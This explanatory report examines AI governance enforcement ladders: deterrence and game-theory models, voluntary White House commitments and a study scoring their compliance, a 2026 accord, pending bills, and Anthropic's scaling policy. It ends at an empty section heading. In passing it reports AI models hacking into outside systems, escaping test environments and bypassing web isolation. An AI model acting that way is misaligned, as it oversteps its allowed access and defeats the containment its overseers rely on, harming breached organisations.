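# Enforcement ladders for AI governance, from voluntary commitments to verified physical controls on compute

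## What makes a rule enforceable, and what rivalry does to it

An enforcement ladder ranks the ways to make AI developers keep a rule, from promises to physical controls. A rule might require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, report serious incidents, keep a training run below some size, or stop training until a safeguard is ready. The lowest step, or rung, is the voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law requires a developer to make or keep. Higher rungs include laws with fines, regulators who may inspect, bans on selling chips to certain countries, and limits that act on the chips themselves. Most of these arrangements are aimed at frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

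A rule can have the same wording near the bottom of the enforcement ladder and near the top. A frontier developer might announce that it will train no model with more than a set amount of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. If the rule is only a voluntary commitment, managers who change their minds can start a larger run the same day, and outsiders may learn of it months later or never. If the developer's AI chips (processors built for this work, such as Nvidia's H100) will not run without a current licence, and each licence covers only a set number of operations, the managers must first obtain another licence or defeat the hardware.

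### Four kinds of strength

Calling the chip licence "stronger" mixes four separate questions: whether the rule binds in law, whether anyone would see a breach, whether anyone would punish it, and whether a breach is physically possible.

A rule can be legally binding even if regulators cannot check whether developers follow it. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (a FLOP is one floating-point operation, the unit for counting training compute). A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, also tied reporting duties to compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty technical mechanisms, points out that such rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none of the EU, the US and the UK had set up an independent technical means of checking them. These rules lack verification,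 which means gathering evidence, independent of a party's own word, on whether it keeps a rule.

A rule can also carry a sanction, meaning a penalty for those found to have broken it, even when violations are unlikely to be detected. American export controls (legal bans or licence requirements on selling certain goods abroad) carry penalties, but Ansari observes that the controls on AI chips do not in themselves let anyone track a chip after its sale or detect its diversion through a third country. Britain has the opposite problem. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the developers. The institute would know at once if a developer stopped cooperating, but it would have no statutory mandate to insist on testing.

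Physical limits work differently because they act before the breach. Ansari sorts mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and counts both penalties and technical constraints as enforcement. Separating the two is better for comparing rungs because they fail in different ways. A fine requires a court with jurisdiction and a defendant who can pay. A lock on a chip requires neither, but it has to withstand an owner with physical access and plenty of time, and someone still has to detect any failure.

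### The regulatory pyramid

Scholars of regulation described graded enforcement decades before frontier AI. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) sets out an "enforcement pyramid" for a regulator dealing with one firm. The regulator begins with persuasion. If that fails, it escalates to a warning letter, civil fines, prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence, and finally revocation. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Most enforcement should take place at the base of the pyramid, because the firm knows the regulator can escalate to the penalties at the top.

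The pyramid has many steps because a regulator with a single drastic power often cannot use it. If a regulator can only punish a television station by taking it off the air, no politician will accept that for an ordinary offence, and the station's managers know it. The steps also help because managers have different motives. From fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that profit-minded managers exploit a regulator who only persuades, while a regulator who mostly punishes alienates managers who meant to comply anyway. They also cite a study of 96 Australian agencies, which found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. This finding is consistent with the theory but does not test it, because the data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than the others.

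The enforcement ladder differs from the pyramid in that different actors create its rungs. A single regulator controls the pyramid and can escalate as soon as a firm ignores a warning letter. On the ladder, a company writes the pledge, a legislature passes the law, an exporting country bans the sale, and several governments sign the treaty. When a developer breaks a pledge, nobody can move it up to licensed chips until somebody has built that regime. The rungs can also operate at the same time, so that one developer faces a pledge, a statute and an export ban together.

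Ayres and Braithwaite also sketched a second pyramid, which is very nearly a ladder of regimes. It applies to a whole industry and rises from self-regulation to "enforced self-regulation" (firms write their own rules, which the state ratifies and enforces), then to direct regulation with discretionary punishment, and finally to direct regulation with automatic punishment. The government tells the industry that it will move to a higher level if firms abuse their freedom. However, a single state controls every level, and no state has that control over a rival state's developers.

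The idea that upper steps support lower ones still applies. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) compares two American industry self-regulation schemes, the nuclear operators' institute INPO and the chemical industry's Responsible Care. Observers generally consider INPO more successful, and one likely reason is its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can monitor the scheme and impose real sanctions.

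The order in which regulators use these strategies carries over less well to AI. *Responsive regulation*, a later summary on John Braithwaite's website, presumes that regulators try the lower strategies until those fail. A nursing home regulator can learn from a failure and move up the ladder. But AI's worst failures might be irreversible, and the upper rungs take years to build, so regulators who wait for a pledge to fail could have no stronger measure ready.

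### When breaking a rule does not pay

The standard answer to how large a sanction must be comes from the economist Gary Becker. In his essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first printed in 1968), he assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this view, offenders need no special psychology, because what sets them apart is that their benefits and costs differ from other people's.

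For a developer with a rule to keep, let G be the gain from breaking it, p the chance of getting caught, and S the sanction that follows. Breaking the rule brings G for certain and costs S with probability p, so on average it is worth G − p × S. Keeping the rule is worth zero by comparison. Breaking therefore does not pay when

p × S > G.

Under the deterrence condition, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed the gain from breaking the rule. If a forbidden training run would earn a developer a hypothetical $100 million and the chance of getting caught is 20%, the penalty must exceed $500 million. If the law caps penalties at $200 million, the chance must exceed 50%. If the cap is $80 million, no amount of inspection is enough, because a developer certain of getting caught would still come out $20 million ahead.

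Evidence on crime suggests that p matters more than S, although doubling either has the same effect in the formula. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a research summary from the US Department of Justice, rates the chance of getting caught as a vastly more effective deterrent than even draconian punishment. Daniel Nagin, the criminologist whose reviews underlie that summary, specifies in *Deterrence* that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the consequences. These findings concern individuals, who often don't know what the penalty is. A company with a legal department does know, so the difference between the effects of p and S may well be smaller for AI developers, but that isn't enough reason to assume it disappears.

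S also has a ceiling, because a company cannot pay more than it has. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* argues that if ability to pay caps the expected cost of a catastrophe, companies will give catastrophes too little weight. For the worst outcomes, raising the fine stops working at some point, and the only remaining options are a higher p or a physical limit.

But people in companies also care about things other than money. Ayres and Braithwaite report that nursing homes agreed to costly changes in places where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, and that some executives valued a good reputation for its own sake. The deterrence condition therefore describes a hard case, a developer who responds only to payoffs. That is still the right case for judging a rung, because a developer who would have kept the rule anyway does not test the rung.

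### Two games between rivals

Among rivals, G varies, though so far it has been a fixed number. A developer with a competitor one month behind may lose the market by running a slow, careful safety test that a developer with a two-year lead has time for. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* describes the resulting spiral, in which one company cuts its spending on safety to go faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too.

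Whether developers keep a promise under rivalry depends on the payoffs. Two developers have each promised to respect some limit, and each can keep or break that promise. The table shows their payoffs in two versions of this situation, in arbitrary units.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 3 each | 4 each |
| One breaks alone | breaker 4, holder 0 | breaker 3, holder 0 |
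| Both break | 1 each | 1 each |

Two rival developers deciding whether to keep a rule can face a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival keeps the rule, a developer gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by breaking it. If the rival breaks the rule, the developer gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. Since each developer gets 1 more by breaking the rule in either case, both break it and end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it.

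Suppose every breach carries an expected sanction of p × S. Against a rival who holds, the payoff from breaking is then 4 − p × S, compared with 3 from holding. Against a rival who breaks, it is 1 − p × S, compared with 0 from holding. In both cases, holding is the better choice once the expected sanction exceeds 1. This is the deterrence condition again, with G equal to 1. If the chance of getting caught is 25%, the sanction has to exceed 4, the full payoff of a lone breaker.

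The trust dilemma, also known as the stag hunt, swaps two values, so that mutual restraint is now worth 4 and a solo breach 3. Perhaps the developers fear what a race would produce, or value a lead less if it is gained by cutting corners. Each now prefers to hold if the other holds, but still prefers to break if the other breaks, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold. If a developer believes its rival will hold with probability q, holding is worth 4q on average, and breaking is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Holding is better when 4q > 1 + 2q, that is, when q is above 50%.

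Verification alone solves the trust dilemma but not the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust dilemma, inspectors who can show each developer that the other is holding raise q towards 1, and both developers then hold without the threat of a fine. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that is certain its rival is holding still does better by breaking, because it gets 4 instead of 3.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which treats a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma, adds that the checking need not be very good. In its illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and being left behind 0. By the same calculation, each side needs only a little over 11% confidence that the other will show restraint, and would need less if racing were worse relative to the agreement.

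Verification can still make cooperation the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma if someone, possibly the rival, acts on what it finds. Suppose a developer that is caught breaking its promise early enough loses its head start, because the other developer resumes too and both get 1. If the chance of being caught in time is p, breaking the promise is worth 4 − 3p, which is less than the 3 from mutual compliance once p exceeds one third. The threat is believable because the rival gets 1 by resuming and 0 by staying paused. A competitor clause, which lets a developer relax a safeguard if rivals go ahead without it, makes this response part of the original promise. Without verification, the same clause lets a developer drop its safeguard because of a rumour.

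Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out a fuller version for two countries that have agreed to pause. With the payoffs Gan chose, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter a secret advance. But at that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so stopping a reckless rival takes much stronger monitoring than deterring a calculating one.

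Gan's agreement also weakens over time. Chips keep accumulating during a pause (in the model, compute doubles every six months), so a country that starts cheating later catches up faster. The trailing country would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 if it began after two. Monitoring therefore has to become more intense, and in the main example it costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that point to month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the first day. Gan says the national payoffs are assumptions, so the dates are worth little as forecasts, but the mechanism needs only growing compute and a fixed gap in capability.

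Speed of detection matters for the same reason. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that an agreement that relies on verification may look unstable, because a participant could defect suddenly. But if the checks run in nearly real time, a cheater would have perhaps hours to finish something decisive.

Most of the disagreement over which game AI developers are in comes from the payoffs each side assumes. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races in 1978 as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts. On AI, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the pessimistic view that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so whoever pauses alone loses. The formula has no term for a disaster that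 strikes both sides, which makes the prisoner's dilemma almost automatic. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) includes shared disaster in the payoffs, argues that cooperation would lower both that risk and the risk of a rival's decisive advantage, and concludes that the game is a trust dilemma.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the payoffs depend on circumstances, which seems the better approach. In their model, two states choose between pausing and a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If they rate losing control of the AI as costly enough, both pause of their own accord. If they rate that cost low, and especially if they are closely matched, both race. Between these extremes, there are some conditions where the outcome depends on trust, and others where the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races to overtake it. These outcomes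 depend on the cost as governments perceive it. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters and opinion polls, but they concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present. Letters and polls are indirect evidence of what governments believe, and two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a moratorium.

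When designers of a rung don't know whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, a scheme with an adequate expected sanction works in either case, but one that relies on verification and goodwill works only if every party is in the trust dilemma. If one of two developers sees a prisoner's dilemma, it will break the rule, and the other then does better by breaking it too, even if it would much prefer mutual restraint.

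Unlike the developers in the table, commercial rivals interact repeatedly. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* notes that cooperation is generally easier to sustain in repeated games, because a breach can bring retaliation later. It also warns that very rapid AI progress would make the race more like a game played once.

### Why compute

The argument above depends on p, the chance that someone detects a breach. For most of what goes into an AI model, p is low, because developers can copy data, algorithms and finished models in moments and keep them anywhere. Inspecting the model directly is not much help either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* judges current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliable to another party. Inspection can also expose secrets. The political scientists Andrew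 Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work *The Manhattan Trap* draws on, argue that arms control is rare because monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to threaten a state's security.

Reformers who choose to control something physical instead most often choose compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons for this choice.

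Compute is detectable because a large training run often needs thousands of specialised chips in one data centre, drawing a great deal of electricity. Detection is coarse, though. Ansari notes that power readings alone are not enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and that nobody has published false-alarm rates.

Compute is excludable because a seller can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas nobody can recall a file that is already on a thousand computers.

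Compute is countable. Chips come in whole numbers and their operations add up, so lawmakers can write a threshold in FLOP. There is no comparable unit for a model's danger. The count is useful only while compute tracks capability. So far, frontier models have needed more and more compute, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that the amount used in training has doubled roughly every six months over a decade.

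Only a few firms make the hardware for advanced AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Chip design is similarly concentrated, with Nvidia far ahead. A rule that binds these firms therefore affects nearly every frontier developer in the world, including those in countries that never agreed to it, which is also why some governments object.

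None of these properties is permanent. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, and developers are learning to spread a training run over several sites, which makes it harder to detect. A developer under strict rules at home can rent chips abroad. Ansari is most concerned about time, because the on-chip mechanisms a treaty would need will take another 18 months to four years to develop, and then about four more years to reach enough of the world's chips. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to stay concentrated for about that long.

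## White House pledges: the 2023 commitments and the 2026 accord

American frontier developers have twice made safety promises at the White House, under presidents of different parties. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the Biden administration eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, and the companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

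*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the companies kept the eight commitments by breaking them into 30 yes-or-no questions. The table shows the number of questions for each commitment.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find dangers, including weapons and cyber risks | 3 |
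| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | 4 |
| Model weight security | Protect unreleased weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from outside attack and from insiders | 3 |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 |
| Provenance | Develop ways to mark or recognise AI-made sound and images | 4 |
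| Public reporting | Publish capabilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests | 7 |
| Societal risk research | Support safety teams and research, advance privacy, protect children | 4 |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens | 3 |

The first seven companies' commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. A developer some way behind the leaders could therefore release its best model yet without the commitments applying to it. When eight more companies joined, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

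The White House never arranged for anyone to check on the companies or report their progress to the public, and it set no penalty for doing nothing. In the terms of the deterrence condition, the probability of detection (p) depended on outside researchers, journalists and employees willing to talk, and the sanction (S) was whatever embarrassment followed. The arrangement also cost the government very little, since it had no inspectors to pay.

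### Scoring sixteen companies

The closest thing to an inspection was a study by four academics at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, two years after the first signatures. Wang and colleagues took the wording of their questions from the commitments. For example, they wrote four questions for the promise on societal risks, because it has companies "empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children.

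The team scored 16 companies on 30 questions, giving 480 scores in total. They collected blog posts, technical reports, product policies and safety frameworks (a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable). For each company and question, they then used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for anything they had missed, and read the documents it linked to. A company scored 1 on a question if its own publications showed that it had done what the question described, and 0 otherwise. The team excluded anything published after 31 December 2024, along with leaks, press reports and outside analysis. When scorers disagreed, they made the criteria more specific.

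OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 questions, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%, equivalent to four. The average was 53%. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company had a perfect score, so most of the commitments were possible to keep and document.

Companies scored lowest on model weight security, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI, Salesforce and Stability AI. The other five, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must therefore have averaged only a little over half. Weight security matters because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

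Earlier signatories tended to do better. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, all signed in July 2023, and Apple signed last. But those six are also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and they include the largest developers of frontier models. The scores can't separate the effect of signing early from that of being a big company that publishes a lot about its models anyway. Apple also had only five months between signing and the cut-off date.

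Wang and colleagues put part of the blame on the commitments themselves, which often left unclear what a company was supposed to achieve and what evidence would show that it had. "Empowering" a safety team could mean giving it a veto over product launches or a page on the company website. The White House also gave much the same list to companies in quite different businesses, so some that largely do not develop models promised to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that state a goal and the evidence for reaching it, fit the company making them, and can be verified by the public. To allow verification, each company could report six months after signing on what it had done about each promise.

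### What a public score leaves out

A company could keep its promise and still score zero on this rubric, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies also have a good reason to withhold some information, since detailed descriptions of their defences against theft would help thieves. The 17% for weight security could therefore reflect poor security across the industry or decent security that companies did not disclose, and readers cannot tell which from the scores.

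A score of 1 relies on the company's own account, so a company that exaggerated could score as well as one that told the truth. The exercise therefore falls short of verification. The searches also went back to the start of 2023, half a year before any company signed. Some of the credited work may have started before the pledges, and the scores don't show what the companies would have done without them.

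The scores are a single snapshot of the period to the end of 2024, so they cannot show whether companies relaxed their safeguards when a competitor got ahead. This is the most serious gap for the enforcement ladder, because that is when a voluntary commitment becomes hard to keep.

### The accord of September 2026

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and that day ordered federal agencies to use the term. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. All six companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the top six in the scoring study, did not sign the accord.

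The accord came after a bad summer. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, recounts that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

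1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
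4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that fixes happen.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The terms Mascellino reports include no deadline, enforcer or penalty, and create no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. He also likened it to "a constitution", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The first description is more accurate, because courts usually enforce constitutions.

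The 2026 accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways. An outsider can check whether a company has a board committee or an external auditor far more easily than whether it has "empowered" anybody. The accord is also aimed at companies that train frontier models, which partly answers the complaint about giving every company the same list, though Nvidia's main business is selling chips.

But this arrangement does little to help outsiders enforce the commitments, because the company appoints the auditor, who reports to the company's board. If a control fails, directors are likelier to hear of it, but rivals, regulators and the public are hardly more likely to find out. That does nothing to build the confidence between rivals that is needed in a trust dilemma. If the signatories had adopted the six-month report that Wang and colleagues recommend, the first reports would be due at the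 end of March 2027.

The accord also adds little burden for its signatories. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the six companies already had several of the accord's practices in place, and auditors could build on a standard for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC published in 2025. Deutscher adds that existing controls don't always hold. The OpenAI model behind a breach at the AI company Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. The promise of internal controls mostly restates what leading developers already do, so any gain in safety has to come from the people checking them.

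### A start, or mission accomplished

The easiest argument for the accord is speed, since a voluntary commitment needs only signatures. On the day the executives signed it, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the main Senate negotiations were at a standstill, while Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson offered "steady hands" but no legislation.

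The companies' consent also has some value. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. There is a reasonable case for preferring cooperation. Wang and colleagues, who are sceptical of voluntary schemes, grant that such schemes let companies try different ways of meeting a goal and aim at something other than minimising legal risk.

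Defenders can also point to the accord's text, which says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. On this view, the companies are paying to test measures that could later become law.

Thirteen days before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sent Senate leaders a letter, nearly all of which applies to the accord. They called recent voluntary transparency commitments a step forward, but one that would go only as far as the companies allowed. They asked for mandatory, independent audits and for safety standards written by the government. They also argued that neither lawmakers nor the public could tell whether companies were following their own commitments, as the scoring study had found a year earlier.

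On the day of the signing, as Basu recounts, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report gave the critics another argument, since it showed that executives can overrule an internal team that finds a problem. The accord's board committee is meant to address this, but it will work only if directors are willing to slow the company down while competitors carry on.

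The weakest part of the case for voluntary pledges is the hope that they will lead to law. The 2023 signatories also promised to keep their commitments until regulation arrived, and three years later Congress had not passed a frontier AI law. A pledge can show legislators which measures are practical, but it can also give them a reason to do nothing. Signatories and officials already disagreed about which of these the 2026 accord would do. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks, in Basu's account, treated the work as finished.

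### Bills that would turn promises into duties

The most developed House proposal began in June 2026 as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call (2026) reported. In exchange, developers would take on federal duties that closely resemble those in the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Developers would review their safety frameworks every year, publish material changes within 30 days and issue a transparency report with each new frontier model.

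Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, dated 22 July 2026, would back similar duties with civil penalties. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the bill includes a public registry of developers, transparency reports, and mandatory reporting of critical safety incidents to a federal under secretary. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day.

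That fine is ample for a late report, where a company gains little by breaking the rule, but it may not be for a concealed danger in a flagship model. One violation lasting a whole year would cost at most $365 million, and OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If hiding the danger protected even a thousandth of that value, or $1.4 billion, a fine for one violation could not satisfy the deterrence condition even if detection were certain. Several violations at once would raise the total, but the bill would still be better at enforcing paperwork rules than at influencing decisions on which the company's future depends.

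Senators have concentrated more on detection. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in mid-September 2026.

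Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has a similar idea, but his Secure AI Act, S.5061, would make the National Security Agency the examiner and give it access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* contrasts this with the White House's existing voluntary framework. An examiner with access to the model need not rely on what the developer chooses to publish, and that reliance was the main weakness of the 2023 scores.

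These schemes also have to define which models they cover. A July bill text published by Sen. Warner's office (2026) would have the Commerce Secretary set up an AI risk board within 90 days. It defines a frontier model by high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. This definition is closer to what legislators care about than a FLOP count, but someone has to test a model or guess its abilities to know whether the law applies.

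Warner tried to pass another measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, on the day of the accord. He asked the Senate for unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) relays this account from Warner's office. The Senate did not vote the bill down, so the episode shows little about how much support it has. Warner promised to keep pushing, and expected Congress to stay away until after the 3 November election.

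Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was working on a different bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. By the end of the month, Cruz was telling Everett and Gold that there was still no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the election.

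Other proposals would apply later, once a model is dangerous or has done damage. A House "kill switch" bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, July 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A House Democrat's draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

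### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic has also drafted legislation. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already there. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, evaluators would have needed no licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The court test matters more for enforcement. Under a licence, a developer has to satisfy the regulator before going ahead, whereas under this draft the regulator would have had to prove such a risk, probably with evidence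 that the developer held.

Amodei followed with his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November. It is an early outline of possible legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outsiders with the access of an employee), speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

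The power to block training would put this outline higher on the enforcement ladder than most of the bills. A test before release comes too late if a model escapes during development, and the incidents of summer 2026 included models that broke out of test environments. But to use this power, officials would have to know what a developer was training and judge the danger before the model was finished. This is probably why the outline pairs the power with evaluators inside the company.

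The proposal met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The worry here is that would-be competitors can't absorb the cost of audits and waiting periods as a company with thousands of staff can.

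Amodei's essay partly answers the charge. Anthropic has begun to follow the framework voluntarily, and Amodei writes that it has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. This is some evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't refute the charge, because a law requiring what Anthropic already does would burden Anthropic less than anyone else. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, but their support doesn't help much either, since they are incumbents too.

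A better reply is that a developer caught in a prisoner's dilemma has an honest reason to want a rule that binds everyone. A sincere company and a scheming one would both ask for regulation, so the bill's terms are better evidence than its author's motives. If the heavy duties fall only on the largest developers, as some do in the FRONTIER Act, small competitors have less to fear. Capture can also produce a weak rule that does little except displace stricter ones. The safety advocates' objections to Anthropic's October draft fit that kind of capture better than the kind Sacks had in mind.

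## Anthropic's promise to pause training

In September 2023, two months after signing the first of the White House pledges, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), an early safety framework. In it, the company promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards for them. The White House pledges did not require any company to stop training a model. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026. It had not yet had to choose between pausing alone and keeping up with less careful rivals, but it thought the choice likely enough to prepare for.

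### How the 2023 policy worked

The policy consisted of if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to have certain safeguards ready if a model reached a certain capability. The company grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, and it required stronger defences against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. When it replaced the policy, it recalled that this was because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify (Anthropic, 2026).

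Staff had to test for the listed capabilities every three months, or sooner if a model's effective compute (a measure that accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips) had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to give a warning with a sixfold margin in effective compute before the model reached the threshold. If the next set of safeguards was not ready in time, the company had to pause training.

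The promise to pause gave the safeguards a deadline, because managers who wanted to launch a model needed the security and misuse teams to finish first. This seems to have worked at least once. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

But Anthropic could always change the rule without outside agreement. Its board approved amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no shares in the company. Under an exception in the original text, Anthropic could also envisage "a substantial loosening" of its restrictions if a rogue state or similar actor were scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it added a much broader exception, under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer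 passed a threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to act.

Anthropic amended its policy several times. In October 2024 it doubled the testing interval to six months, and decided that a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help would trigger further tests instead of stricter safeguards. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that the relevant threats mostly did not depend on theft. That may be right, but the company changed what its rule required just as the rule began to apply.

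### What version 3.0 removed and added

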